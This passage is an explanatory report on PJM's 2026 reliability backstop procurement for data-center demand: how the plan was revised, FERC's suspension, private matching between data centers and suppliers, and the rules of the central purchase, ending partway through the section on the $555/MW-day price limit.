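PJM rewrote the April plan in less than six weeks. In May its board moved the central purchase up from March 2027 to September 2026 and decided to run private matching at the same time. The board also replaced the 15 GW target with the shortfall from the next base auction, which turned out to be 6,831 MW. On September 29, the day before bidding was due to open, FERC accepted the new version but suspended it for five months. PJM refiled on October 29 and now plans to open bidding on March 1, 2027, the month it originally proposed.

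| Date (2026) | Target | Order of the two parts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | About 15 GW for both parts together | Matching from September 2026, then central purchase from March 2027 | Replaced in May |
| May 19–27 | Shortfall in the 2028/2029 auction, not yet known | In parallel: matching from June, central purchase from September | Adopted by the board, with changes, on July 27 |
| July 31 | 6,831 MW, less new supply under private contracts | In parallel: central purchase bids from September 30 to October 21 | Accepted by FERC on September 29 but suspended for five months |
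| October 29 | About 6,800 MW, to be recalculated | In parallel: matching under way, central purchase bids from March 1 to 28, 2027 | Awaiting FERC's decision in early December |

### The May decision

The board announced the change in a May 19 letter to PJM's members. Its chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk to PJM" because large loads were growing so fast (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up ‘backstop’ reliability auction to September*). She added that data centers could still sign private contracts for supply in later years.

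The board's second reason concerned the "connect and manage" rules for cutting off data centers in a shortage, which PJM was still drafting. A data center deciding whether to pay for new supply needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. The board warned that appeals could leave the rules uncertain until 2027, according to Utility Dive. If so, buyers might not have signed many contracts by March, and the six months PJM had set aside for negotiations would have achieved little. The board therefore combined its consultations on the purchase and the rules. It also argued that an earlier purchase would let PJM start reforming its markets sooner.

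Between April 13 and May 6, Charles River Associates collected confidential answers for PJM about the terms on which companies would sign private contracts or take part in a central purchase. It received about 450 responses from suppliers, buyers and regulators. PJM reported a strong preference for private matching and said an overwhelming majority of the suppliers and buyers were ready to start at once.

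Those answers are a good reason for starting the matching in June instead of September, but a weaker reason for bringing forward the central purchase, which was not the option most respondents preferred. The questionnaire was also confidential, and answering it did not commit anyone to build or buy anything.

### Two parts with separate jobs

In April, private contracts and the central purchase shared one target. The design PJM published on May 27 gave each a separate purpose. The central purchase would make up the shortfall in the 2028/2029 auction alone, and matching would find supply for later growth.

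The two parts still overlap. If a data center already counted in the 2028/2029 forecast signs a contract for new supply, PJM subtracts that supply from the central purchase so that it doesn't buy twice for the same customer. For example, 1,000 MW of such contracts would cut the target from 6,831 MW to 5,831 MW.

PJM set no target for private contracts, so comparing the new target with the old one is misleading. Since May, PJM has had no single figure for how much new supply the whole effort should produce. The 15 GW target in many descriptions of the plan applies only to the April version.

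The board could not have known the new target when it announced the change, because the auction did not open until June 30. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected about 9 GW (Utility Dive printed "9 MW," evidently an error). PJM justified the new method by citing the board's January instruction on the full reliability requirement. The change also took the final decision on quantity away from the electric distributors.

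PJM changed several other terms in May. Commitments would now run for a fixed period ending in 2043, and load-serving entities would pay instead of distributors. PJM would favor projects that could open earliest, but it extended the final opening deadline by a year, to June 2032, so buying six months sooner did not guarantee that the power would arrive sooner.

### Pressure from FERC

In April, FERC's chair, Swett, criticized the March date. She went further at PJM's annual meeting on May 12, saying that if PJM could not do its job across such a large and varied territory, "perhaps it simply has grown too big to function," Argus Media's *FERC chair questions PJM’s ability to function* (2026) reported. She also announced a July 23 conference on how PJM makes decisions.

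A week later, the board moved the purchase up. Jefferies linked the two events, telling clients that it was not surprised by PJM's "swift response" and that faster action should ease some of the pressure from FERC.

PJM cited reliability, but the timing suggests that this was only part of the reason. On April 10, PJM already knew that an auction had fallen short and that data center demand was rising quickly, yet it chose March 2027. By May 19, it had received the industry's responses and its members' alternative proposals, but it had also heard the head of its regulator question whether it should exist in its present form. It is hard to believe that Swett's criticism made no difference, though the timing doesn't prove that it decided the matter.

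At the July conference, Swett gave PJM's members until the end of September to agree on governance changes and said FERC would otherwise use its full legal authority to impose them. Peter Lake, a White House energy official, told the same meeting that the administration "will not tolerate continued failure," according to *FERC warns PJM's power market players against inaction* (Tamborrino, Camacho and Aton, 2026).

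### The July decision and filing

PJM had planned to file with FERC in early June, but combining the two consultations took longer. Meetings continued until June 30, and the board announced its decision on July 27. This pushed the filing back by almost two months, even though PJM had moved the purchase that depended on it forward by six months.

The board largely adopted the PJM staff's proposal over a rival plan that more than two-thirds of members had backed in a sector-weighted vote. Conboy said the rival plan relied on voluntary subscriptions, which could not assure PJM of buying enough to cover the shortfall. The board made some concessions to critics, including a limit on the average price and a narrow right for some distributors to opt out.

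It also told staff how to treat data centers that arrive later. Starting with the auction for 2029/2030, PJM would leave new large loads out of the demand it buys for unless they were already in the 2028/2029 forecast or had brought enough new supply of their own. This was meant to protect existing customers from higher capacity prices. It would also help keep the central purchase a one-time event, because new data centers without their own supply would not add to the shortfall in later auctions.

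PJM filed the purchase rules on July 31, in FERC docket ER26-3380. Under the schedule in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), sellers would submit bids from September 30 to October 21, and PJM would choose among them and publish the results by December 2. The process would take nine weeks, compared with the four to six months PJM had allowed in April. PJM wanted to finish before the December base auction so that any selected plants due to open in time could take part in it.

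The timetable left no time to deal with objections. PJM held a workshop on the bidding rules on August 10 and a training session for bidders on September 14, both before FERC had ruled. In a draft guide for bidders, PJM (2026) expected the rules to take effect on September 29, the 60th day after the filing and the end of the normal notice period. Bidding would open the next morning.

PJM filed the connect and manage rules separately, under the new name Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It had merged the two subjects for discussion but split them again for FERC's review.

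### What "accepted and suspended" means

FERC took the full 60 days to act on the proposal. According to a summary by Troutman Energy Report (2026), its September 29 order accepted the proposal, suspended it for five months and opened a hearing on three issues: how to divide the cost, how much collateral load-serving entities must post, and what a transmission owner would owe if it left PJM.

FERC has accepted the filing but has not yet decided that the charge is just and reasonable. If FERC cannot settle the questions a filing raises within the notice period, Section 205 of the Federal Power Act allows it to accept the filing, delay its effect and examine the disputed parts in the meantime. A company that files an increased charge has to prove that the charge meets the just and reasonable standard.

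FERC suspended the new rules for five months, the longest delay the law allows. If the hearing is still going on after that, the rules take effect anyway, and FERC can later order refunds of any increase it finds excessive. FERC often suspends filings for only one day, which preserves the right to refunds with little delay.

A one-day suspension would have let PJM open bidding almost on schedule and sign commitments of up to 15 years while FERC was still deciding the disputed rules on who pays. Canceling a power plant's contract after the developer has borrowed against it is harder than refunding an overcharge.

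FERC planned a "paper hearing," in which the parties argue in writing instead of questioning witnesses before a judge. It also opened a proceeding under section 206 of the act, which allows it to set replacement terms itself if it finds the existing ones unjust. Under section 205, FERC mostly judges what a company has proposed.

FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by submitting a new section 205 filing that addressed the commission's concerns. A new filing would start another 60-day review period, whereas a hearing could last well beyond the suspension.

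PJM's news site said FERC's order had "largely accepted" the plan, while Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, described the approval as only partial. Both descriptions are defensible because FERC left most of the design out of the hearing, but PJM could not use any of the design until the end of February.

### The postponement

PJM called off the bidding it had planned to open on September 30. In response, Swett criticized what she called a "mess" at PJM. In April she had objected to a purchase in March 2027, but an order from her commission had since made that roughly the earliest possible date.

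PJM's schedule made that outcome more likely. If it had filed in early June as first planned, the 60 days would have ended in early August, leaving several weeks to answer objections before September. Even then, a five-month suspension would have pushed the purchase into January.

In his May 5 letter to the governors, Mills had also warned that unclear rules on who would pay might provoke protests at FERC and discourage companies from taking part. PJM needed the states to settle part of that question, but FERC's three issues concerned PJM's own rules, which it could change without waiting for the states.

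In January the Trump administration called for an auction by September, but on October 9 it backed the FERC order that had delayed it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) said large users should pay for the generation and infrastructure they need, and urged PJM to comply promptly. The department still described the power purchase as urgent.

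On the same day, FERC rejected most of the separate plan for cutting power to data centers that lack new supply. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* that FERC found the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. FERC did accept a definition of "large load" and a PJM registry of such customers. The decision left unsettled the rules that the board had considered essential for private contracts.

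### The October refiling

PJM took up FERC's invitation. It reviewed a revised proposal with its members on October 22 and filed it a week later, changing its treatment of all three disputed issues. It also removed an opt-out for certain municipal and cooperative utilities, and gave bidders more time to correct faulty offers. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives the new schedule:

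- Before March 1, 2027: electric distributors report their new large loads to PJM.
- March 1: bidding opens.
- March 28: bidding closes.
- April 28: PJM sets the final target and the amount of supply it will buy.
- May 10: PJM publishes the results.

The target is still the 2028/2029 shortfall, but PJM will recalculate it with newer information instead of using the July auction's figure of 6,831 MW. Jefferies said the new figure could be as low as 630 MW after utilities cut their forecasts of large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*).

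Each version of the plan has PJM setting the target later in the process. In May, PJM planned to finish adjusting the target five business days before bidding opened. By July, it planned to adjust the target while bids were coming in, and under the October schedule it would set the final target a month after bidding closed. A later target should be more accurate, which matters if the forecasts are falling, but developers would have to prepare offers without knowing whether PJM wanted several large plants or only one.

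The delay also reversed the order of the central purchase and the base auction for 2029/2030. If that auction goes ahead in December 2026, PJM will hold it without knowing what the central purchase will add. Under the May design, a plant selected after a year's base auction could still sell capacity for that year in one of the smaller follow-up auctions. The central purchase's results on May 10 would come in the same month as PJM's next scheduled base auction.

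PJM continued with private matching throughout. It invited companies to take part on June 9, closed the invitation on July 21 and expected to propose the first matches in August. It planned to continue matching for six to nine months, until sometime between February and May 2027. PJM still describes the matching and the central purchase as parallel, but most of the matching should now happen first, much as it would have under the April plan.

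As of early December, FERC had not decided on the refiling. The usual 60-day period from October 29 ends on December 28, about two months before bidding is due to open. If FERC rejected the new version, the rules it suspended in September could still take effect when the five-month suspension ends, with the disputed terms still subject to change. PJM would then have to decide whether to buy under those rules or wait again.

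### The market review

PJM also opened a larger review of its markets on May 6 with its paper on market design, and expects to propose long-term reforms after consulting its members. The review covers capacity, energy and ancillary services, which are the reserves and other services that keep the grid stable from moment to moment. PJM wants to find rules under which investors will build enough plants without PJM having to buy them. PJM and the governors call this a return to "market fundamentals."

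The need for new power is much larger than the central purchase. Conboy wrote that demand from new large loads could grow by about 70 GW by 2038, roughly ten times the 2028/2029 shortfall. She also noted that power plant owners had closed about 15 GW of generation since 2022.

One question for the review is whether data centers should remain in the same capacity market as other customers. When PJM designed the purchase, it considered removing the new plants and the demand they would serve from the base auction. It decided against this in May because it did not want to use a one-time measure to begin separating large loads from other customers. In July, however, the board moved toward such a separation by instructing that data centers without new supply be excluded from future auctions.

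If the purchase goes ahead, the review will have to account for commitments already made to the selected plants. Those commitments could last until May 2043, and PJM would require the plants to remain capacity resources under whatever rules replace the current ones.

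## How does PJM match data centers with new power plants?

In facilitated matching, the consultancy Charles River Associates collects confidential details from developers of new supply and from data centers and other large electricity users. It introduces companies whose projects fit together, and they then negotiate on their own. PJM does not sign the contracts, supply a standard one or require anyone to reach a deal. The process opened on June 9, 2026, and continued after FERC suspended the central purchase in September. By early December, PJM had not announced any signed contracts.

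### Why PJM thought a broker would help

PJM acknowledged in April that large electricity users already sign contracts with power plants without its help, but argued that its involvement would have two benefits. Buyers and sellers would all be looking for partners at the same time, while PJM prepared its own purchase. A broker could also arrange deals among more than two companies, such as one data center buying from several suppliers.

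PJM already had a public bulletin board in its online Capacity Exchange system, where companies can post notices about capacity. PJM says few companies use it because the notices are public and nobody coordinates the search. PJM gives no usage figures, but the explanation is plausible. A data center developer that advertised for 600 MW in one part of Ohio would reveal where it planned to build to its competitors and anyone selling land there.

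Many-to-one matching matters because data centers and power projects tend to differ in size. Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop RFI Summary* (2026) reports that, among projects companies described in the spring, the average large load was about 850 MW and the average supply project about 350 MW. The medians were closer, at roughly 300 and 200 MW, but accreditation reduces the capacity credited to each supply project. A typical data center would therefore need more than one typical supply project.

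The idea of pairing a large load with a group of suppliers predates the April plan. Levitt, Pfeifenberger and colleagues (2025) presented it to PJM's members in *Proposed Options for Bilateral Integration of Generation Portfolios and Load (BIGPAL)*, a proposal that the Brattle Group developed with the energy company Eolian. They noted that PJM expected about 23 GW of new load by 2030 but only about 12 GW of new accredited capacity, and argued that such pairings would bring new supply online faster.

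The biggest technology companies have their own staff for buying power, so they probably need introductions least. A broker may be more useful to smaller data center companies and to power plant developers who don't know which sites need power.

### From application to introduction

Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Procurement Bilateral Request for Proposal (RFP)* (2026) invited power developers, plant owners, data center companies, utilities and large industrial users to respond by noon on July 21. Respondents described each project on a standard form.

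| | Suppliers | Large loads |
|---|---|---|
| Location | PJM zone and place in the connection queue | PJM zone and local utility |
| Size | Installed and expected accredited capacity | Power requested and expected demand at the system peak |
| Timing | Earliest opening date and progress through PJM's grid studies | Earliest and latest acceptable start, and how quickly demand will grow |
| Contract | Shortest and longest acceptable term, and willingness to split output among buyers | Shortest and longest acceptable term, and preferred technology |
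| Finances | Progress in raising money, and guarantees required from a buyer | Credit rating, and guarantees the buyer can offer |

Charles River Associates excluded projects whose forms lacked required information. Leaving out recommended details lowered a project's score and could mean fewer introductions.

According to Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop Bilateral Matchmaking Process Overview* (2026), the matching has three steps:

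1. The consultants rule out pairs that cannot work because of location, timing or minimum size.
2. They score the remaining pairs on how likely the companies are to sign, judging how well the quantities fit, whether the buyer's finances are strong enough and whether the two sides want similar contracts.
3. They give each large load a shortlist of suppliers, taking account of preferred technologies and how far each project has advanced. They share only contact details and arrange a first meeting.

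From then on, the companies handle everything themselves, including any agreement to keep their talks confidential.

The consultants compare all possible combinations of data centers and plants at once. If they matched data centers one at a time, the first might get its best option even though that plant was the only workable one for the next. They repeat the process in rounds, returning projects to the pool when they find no match or talks fail.

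They can also relax the location test in later rounds. At first they favor suppliers in the data center's zone or close to it on the grid. If a data center only wants to cover its accredited capacity, they may look farther away, because distance matters less for capacity than for delivering electricity to the site.

The buyer's finances matter because a developer may borrow against 15 years of payments. A newly formed data center company might have to offer a guarantee from its parent or a bank's letter of credit. The newsletter Electron Economics (2026) called the plan "a sorting machine," arguing that companies with the strongest balance sheets will get private contracts while everyone else pays for what PJM buys. The scoring method gives some support to the claim about private contracts. Whether everyone else pays depends on how PJM and the states divide the cost.

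A match doesn't move a project forward in PJM's connection queue. Developers whose projects PJM is studying can use its latest cost estimates in their negotiations, but others have to make their own estimates using PJM's planning models. Developers of many of the newest projects had little cost information, because PJM did not expect to finish the first phase of studies for its latest group until November 24, four months after the response deadline. A developer who agreed on a price before then risked learning later that the necessary grid upgrades would cost much more than expected.

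### A 600 MW example

A hypothetical data center expects to use 600 MW when demand on PJM's system peaks. The July auction's ratio was about 0.94 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand, so the data center would need about 564 MW of accredited capacity (600 × 0.94).

Charles River Associates introduces the data center to a gas plant developer, a battery developer and a demand-response aggregator, which signs up other electricity users to cut their consumption on request. All the ratings and dates are assumptions, although PJM rated its reference gas turbine at 79% for 2028/2029.

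| Supplier | Amount under contract | Assumed rating | Accredited capacity | Assumed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand-response aggregator | 80 MW | 90% | 72 MW | 2028 |
| Battery | 140 MW | 70% | 98 MW | 2029 |
| Gas plant | 500 MW | 79% | 395 MW | 2031 |
| Total | 720 MW | | 565 MW | |

A 600 MW gas plant accredited at 79% would provide 474 MW of accredited capacity, 90 MW less than the data center needs. Meeting the whole need with gas would take a plant of about 714 MW.

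Combining suppliers also helps with timing. The aggregator can start first because it doesn't have to build a plant. Together with the battery, it provides 170 MW of accredited capacity from 2029, two years before the gas plant opens. But if the data center opened at full size in 2028, it would depend on the region's existing supply for most of its needs until 2031. The arrangement would work much better for a data center that opened in stages, which is one reason the form includes a question about how quickly demand will grow.

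The gas plant could be larger than 500 MW and sell the rest to another data center. This is one-to-many matching, which PJM added to its description of the process after April.

More suppliers also mean more contracts that can fail. If the battery developer dropped out, the data center would be 97 MW short and might need another round of matching. A plant's accreditation rating can also change. If the gas plant's rating fell to 76%, as the reference turbine's did for 2029/2030, its 500 MW would count for 380 MW instead of 395. Sellers carry this risk in the central purchase, but the two sides of a private contract have to decide who makes up the missing 15 MW.

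### What each side wants

Developers want long contracts mainly because banks will lend against a decade or more of payments from a buyer with good credit. Of the supply projects that companies described in the spring, 65% needed a contract of at least ten years.

Buyers seemed willing to sign long contracts. For large-load projects, 42% of respondents preferred terms of ten years or more, and another 55% were flexible. The answers didn't cover price, but they suggest that contract length should not prevent many deals.

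Public Service Enterprise Group (PSEG), a New Jersey energy company, has confirmed that its power generation business is taking part. Utility Dive's *PSEG offers data center supply proposals in PJM’s bilateral contracting process* (2026) reported in August that PSEG had made several proposals in New Jersey and elsewhere in PJM. PSEG's chief executive, Ralph LaRossa, saw an opportunity in long-term contracts but gave no details, saying PJM's plans and demand forecast were still changing.

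PSEG was also talking to potential customers about buying output from its existing nuclear plants. Such a deal could give a data center a steady price, but only the extra output from expanding the plants would add to the region's supply.

*In PJM, power developers are ready to build* (Thomas, 2026) argued that developers mainly lacked enough transmission and contracts with data centers. Thomas has a stake in that conclusion as president of the PJM Power Providers Group, a trade association. Thomas pointed out that 220 GW of projects had just entered PJM's latest round of grid studies. That is evidence that developers want to build, but they have often abandoned projects at later stages.

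Matching appeals to data centers mainly because it gives them a way to bring their own new supply. Under PJM's connect and manage plan, data centers that did so would have had some protection from power cuts. FERC rejected most of that plan in October, so data centers have to decide whether to pay for new supply without knowing how much protection they will get.

A private contract also gives the buyer choices that the central purchase does not. PJM plans to buy only capacity, without matching individual plants to data centers or considering their locations within its territory. A data center that wants electricity at a fixed price, or a solar farm nearby, has to arrange it privately. PJM also intended private deals for buyers willing to pay more than the price limit in its own purchase, for instance to get a plant sooner.

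### How a private contract reduces the central purchase

Under PJM's June proposal, a private contract reduces the central purchase only if it is final and the supply is new. The data center must also have a signed service agreement with its utility and expect to start in the 2028/2029 delivery year. These rules apply whether the companies met through PJM or on their own.

If the 600 MW data center in the example met these conditions, its three contracts would reduce the target by 565 MW. They would not reduce it if the data center planned to open in 2030, because the central purchase covers only the 2028/2029 shortfall.

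PJM also limits how much it subtracts in each area to the new demand it forecasts there for summer 2028. If that forecast were 400 MW, PJM would subtract only 400 of the 565 MW. Without the limit, extra supply in one area could reduce what PJM bought for data centers in another.

PJM would subtract some supply that could not compete in the central purchase, such as extra capacity that uses spare room in an existing plant's grid connection. It would also subtract new plants in a utility's state-approved plan and data centers that commit to cutting their own use.

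These deductions could matter much more if the target shrinks. The 565 MW in the example is about 8% of the July shortfall. But if the new figure is 630 MW, the low Jefferies estimate that Howland reported, one deal of that size would cover 90% of it, and a few could leave PJM with nothing to buy.

PJM would reduce its central purchase once the companies had signed a private contract, even if the plant didn't open until June 2032, the same deadline as in the central purchase. In the central purchase, PJM would favor plants that open early and charge sellers for delays, whereas the companies in a private contract decide what happens if the plant is late. If the developer later gave up, the central purchase would already be over, and PJM would have no replacement for that supply.

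### Why bidders cannot leave for a private deal

Charles River Associates encourages developers to take part in both matching and the central purchase. But PJM's *DRAFT Manual Language for Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), published in August, treats a bid in the central purchase as willingness to take on a binding commitment. A developer who has bid cannot withdraw the bid to sign with a data center. If PJM selects the project, Charles River Associates removes it from matching. Otherwise, the developer can return to matching and look for a private buyer.

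Without this rule, a developer could bid in the central purchase while holding out for a better private offer. PJM might then choose a plant that was no longer available. Each late private deal could also change both the supply on offer and the amount needed, which would make PJM's calculation harder.

Under the October schedule, bidders would wait six to ten weeks for the results on May 10, 2027, and could not accept a private offer in the meantime. Developers would therefore have good reason to settle private negotiations before bidding. A data center that took too long to negotiate might lose its preferred plant to PJM, at least until May.

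Unsuccessful bidders might have little time to return to the matching process, since PJM planned to end it by May. They could still negotiate privately after that, but PJM would not help them find a buyer.

### What companies have offered so far

The April 17 request for information, Charles River Associates' *PJM Reliability Backstop* (2026), drew 456 submissions from 119 organizations, the only published totals.

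| | Supply | Large loads |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 397 | 47 |
| Organizations | 87 | 21 |
| Total size | About 136 GW | About 40 GW (47 × 850 MW) |
| Ready to engage immediately | 72% | 91% |

The other 12 submissions were about regulation and came from 11 utilities in seven states. The 40 GW figure is an estimate based on the published average, because Charles River Associates gave no total for large loads.

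Suppliers proposed 136 GW of capacity, more than three times what large-load customers wanted, but the two totals are not directly comparable. The supply total is installed capacity and includes renewables and batteries, so its accredited total would be lower. It also includes some existing plants, because their owners could respond to the request even though PJM wanted new supply. About 9% of the supply projects were already operating.

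Few of the new supply projects were close to opening. Only 3% were under construction, and another 7% had all their permits. Most developers were aiming to open in the early 2030s, while Charles River Associates described most of the large-load projects as advanced. Buyers would have many proposals to choose from, but far fewer plants that could open when they needed power.

Utilities were less prepared than either group. They supported matching in principle but said they lacked the rates, ways to recover costs and regulatory approvals they needed to take part. They expected to need at least six months, and in some cases more than a year. If that time is counted from May 2026, some utilities would not be ready until after PJM's central purchase. This could delay deals where a data center must buy its power from the local utility, because the utility would have to sign the supply contract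 and recover the cost from the data center.

PJM has published no comparable figures for the June call for proposals, so the number of companies that responded, the megawatts they offered or sought, and the number of matches are unknown. Charles River Associates expected the first matches in late August, and Utility Dive reported in early August that the first deals might follow before September. On October 29, PJM Inside Lines said only that the work was continuing.

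PJM has not named the companies because of confidentiality. It has also released no totals, although the rules for the June call allow it to publish anonymous summaries and it released the spring figures within three weeks of the deadline.

Companies may have signed contracts without announcing them, and many negotiations could still be under way, so the lack of announcements doesn't show that matching has failed. In April, PJM allowed six months for these talks. On that schedule, talks that began in late August would finish around the end of February 2027, just before bidding is due to open in the central purchase.

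## How would PJM's central purchase work?

PJM would choose new capacity from binding offers and guarantee each winner, until May 2043, the price it asked for. Winners would also sell that capacity in PJM's ordinary auctions, and a contract for differences would bring their revenue to the agreed price.

The terms for sellers come mainly from the July 31 filing, and the October amendment left most of them unchanged. They differ considerably from the April version in PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement*.

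| | April proposal | July filing, as amended in October |
|---|---|---|
| Length of commitment | 2 to 15 years, at the seller's choice | From the plant's first delivery year to the end of 2042/2043, at most 15 years |
| Latest opening date | June 1, 2031 | June 1, 2032 |
| Order of selection | Lowest average price | Earliest delivery year, then lowest price |
| Price limit | Undecided | Average of $555/MW-day across all winners |
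| 20% charge | On any missing capacity, while connect and manage lasts | Only until the plant opens |
| Seller's collateral | Present value of possible penalties over the term | Three years of the 20% charge |

### What PJM would buy

PJM would buy only accredited capacity, so the owner of a winning gas plant would still sell its electricity in the energy market and keep the proceeds. Each offer states a price and a quantity for every delivery year. The price can vary from year to year, but the seller cannot change it later.

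Every commitment ends on the same date, so a plant that opens later gets a shorter one. Only supply that starts in the 2028/2029 delivery year would get the full 15 years that the White House and the governors asked for in January. A plant opening in June 2031 would get 12 years, and one opening at the June 2032 deadline would get 11. In April, the seller of a 2031 plant could have asked for a commitment lasting until 2046.

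For the many projects due in the early 2030s, the commitment would last 11 to 13 years, still above the ten-year minimum that many developers need. But a developer with 11 years of guaranteed payments has to recover more of the plant's cost each year than one with 15, or rely on market prices after 2043. Developers of these later projects are therefore likely to ask for higher payments.

Sellers also bear the risk of a lower accreditation rating, because PJM would pay only for the capacity a plant delivers each year, up to its committed amount.

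A bidder can offer somewhat more capacity than the current ratings support. PJM's *DRAFT Manual 18 Attachment F* (2026), an August draft of the bidding rules, sets the limit at 120% of the highest rating PJM projects for that type of resource through 2042/2043. If that rating were 79% for gas turbines, the developer of a 500 MW plant could offer up to 474 MW (500 × 0.79 × 1.2), as long as its grid connection rights covered that much, even though the plant would deliver only 395 MW at that rating.

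Offering the extra 79 MW carries little financial risk for the developer. If the rating rises, the agreed price covers the additional capacity. If it doesn't, the developer loses nothing once the plant is open, because the 20% charge no longer applies to a running plant rated below what its owner offered. The developer's only costs are a larger deposit and, if the plant is late, a larger charge. But PJM would count all 474 MW toward its target, so it could end up with less capacity than it thought it had bought.

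PJM would treat its whole territory as one area, so a new plant in northern Illinois would count as much as one in northern Virginia. PJM doesn't calculate the base auction's local transmission limits 15 years ahead. PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), a June paper with the same title as the April one, warned that data centers in areas with too little local generation could face a higher risk of power cuts even after the purchase.

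### What counts as new supply

PJM would accept new power plants and batteries, and expansions that add physical capacity at existing ones. It would also accept closed plants that return to service, but only if their owners had closed them or announced their closure by April 10, 2026. PJM published its plan that day, so owners can't close a plant in response to the plan and then sell it back as new.

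Plants outside PJM's territory qualify if they are new and have firm rights to send power into it. Their owners must promise not to sell the same capacity to another grid operator. Demand response qualifies if it comes from customers who have not provided it before, or from a new generator or battery at an existing customer's site.

PJM excludes several other ways of getting more capacity:

- plants whose owners postpone their retirement, including those running past their planned closing date under a federal emergency order or a reliability agreement with PJM;
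- nuclear and other plants that extend their licenses;
- plants that switch fuels;
- plants that obtain the right to deliver more capacity without adding equipment;
- new equipment that uses spare room in another plant's grid connection.

The first exclusion is the hardest to defend on reliability grounds alone. Keeping a coal plant open for five more years would immediately fill part of the 2028/2029 gap, whereas a new gas plant might not open until 2032. But if PJM offered long contracts to plants that were about to close, more owners would have a reason to say their plants were closing. The base auction already pays existing plants to stay open, and the January agreement with the governors was about building new plants.

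PJM also had to prevent developers from moving projects from the base auction to the central purchase, which pays more. Developers must notify PJM before offering a planned resource in a base auction. A developer that gave notice for the July 2026 auction can sell that project in the central purchase only if it offered the project in July and PJM did not accept the offer. Without this rule, a developer could have held the project back, enlarged the shortfall, and then earned a higher price for filling it.

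The postponement complicates this rule. The August draft also bars any resource that already has a capacity commitment when bidding opens. PJM wrote that draft expecting to finish the purchase before the December auction, but bidding has moved to March 2027. If the wording stayed the same, a new plant that sold one year of capacity in December would lose its chance at a commitment of more than ten years. A developer who had not yet notified PJM would then do better to skip the December auction.

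### Proving that a project can open on time

PJM and Charles River Associates would first give each offer a pass-or-fail test. The August draft requires the following from developers of power plants and batteries.

| Subject | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Schedule | A construction timetable that reaches operation by June 1, 2032, backed by PJM's own grid study or, for newer projects, an independent engineer's report |
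| Land | Signed leases, purchases or options for the entire site |
| Money | A financing plan, with evidence of serious talks with lenders or investors |
| Permits | A list of every permit needed, with its status and expected date |
| Equipment | A schedule for ordering and delivering major items, and signed orders for anything already on order |
| Experience | At least one comparable project finished in the past 10 years (5 for batteries), by the developer or its construction contractor |
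| Gas supply, for gas plants | At minimum, notice of a pipeline expansion large enough to supply the plant |

In October PJM dropped the land test for projects it is already studying, according to PJM Inside Lines. Developers also get time after bidding closes to supply missing documents. The August draft gave them at most five days, all before the deadline, so a developer who filed on the last morning could have lost out over a missing signature.

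To pass these tests, a developer needs a credible plan more than finished steps, and doesn't need to have any permits yet. In June PJM wanted documents, such as a signed agreement, showing that a developer had secured its major equipment. The August draft seems to let developers submit a schedule instead for anything they haven't yet ordered, although PJM will not accept a letter of intent from a manufacturer.

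Given current delivery times, a developer who waited for the results in May 2027 before ordering a gas turbine would probably receive it in 2030 or 2031. That would allow a year or two to install and test it before the deadline, which is possible but leaves little room for other problems. Stricter tests would have excluded most projects, however, since few have all their permits.

The requirements for demand response are tougher in one respect, because an aggregator must name its sites and have signed agreements covering most of the megawatts it offers, for the full 15 years. A factory owner would have to promise in 2027 to reduce power use on request until 2043. Few businesses can plan that far ahead, so the rule could keep out demand response, even though it needs the least construction of any kind of supply.

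Developers don't need a grid connection agreement to bid, and winners get no priority in the connection queue. Developers must include the cost of grid upgrades in their offers and cannot raise the price if the upgrades cost more than expected. This protects customers from cost overruns, but among otherwise similar projects, it favors those whose developers have underestimated upgrade costs. Those projects are also the most likely to run into financial trouble later.

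### How PJM would choose the winners

PJM would rank the offers that pass by their first delivery year, earliest first. Within each year, it would rank them by levelized cost, a single figure that summarizes prices that may change over the life of the commitment:

levelized cost = present value of (price × accredited capacity) ÷ present value of accredited capacity

Present value gives less weight to later years, using a discount rate of 9.5% a year. Suppose a seller offered the same capacity for two years, at $400/MW-day in the first and $600 in the second. The simple average is $500, but the levelized cost is about $495:

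(400 + 600/1.095) ÷ (1 + 1/1.095) ≈ 495

If the seller reversed the two prices, the levelized cost would be about $505. Sellers can therefore rank slightly better by asking for less at first and more later, which customers might also prefer.

PJM would go down the list until the selected offers covered its target in at least one delivery year up to 2032/2033. In a simplified case with a target of 1,000 MW and three offers at constant prices, the result would be:

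| Offer | First delivery year | Accredited capacity | Levelized cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029/2030 | 500 MW | $650/MW-day | Selected |
| B | 2030/2031 | 500 MW | $450/MW-day | Selected |
| C | 2031/2032 | 500 MW | $400/MW-day | Rejected |

C is the cheapest but loses because it comes last. Under the April rules, PJM would have chosen B and C.

PJM made the change because the shortfall begins in 2028/2029, so capacity that arrives sooner helps more. That is sensible, but the ranking doesn't account for how much a year's delay is worth. In this example, A costs $250/MW-day more than C. To get 500 MW two years sooner, customers would pay about $45.6 million more a year, or roughly $550 million over the 12 years in which both plants would have had commitments.

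A scoring system could weigh price against opening date. In April, PJM and Charles River Associates considered one that would also have included accreditation and contract length, but they rejected it because it required too many subjective judgments. That objection is reasonable for a purchase that losing bidders may challenge at FERC. But a strict ranking also involves a judgment, because in principle a one-year difference in delivery outweighs any difference in price that the overall limit allows.

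PJM would accept or reject each offer whole. In June, PJM preferred to buy slightly too little rather than too much, and it would have skipped offers larger than the remaining gap. The August draft also lets it exceed the target if that is cheaper. This could matter a great deal if the recalculated target is near the 630 MW that Jefferies analysts consider possible, because a single 1,000 MW gas plant accredited at 79% would exceed that target by 160 MW.

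### The $555 limit

PJM would limit the average levelized cost of all selected offers, weighted by megawatts, to $555/MW-day. This is the highest price on the demand curve PJM would have used for the 2028/2029 auction without the price cap. It is about 70% above the $325/MW-day that sellers received in that auction.

In the example, offers A and B are for equal amounts, so their average is:

(650 + 450) ÷ 2 = $550/MW-day

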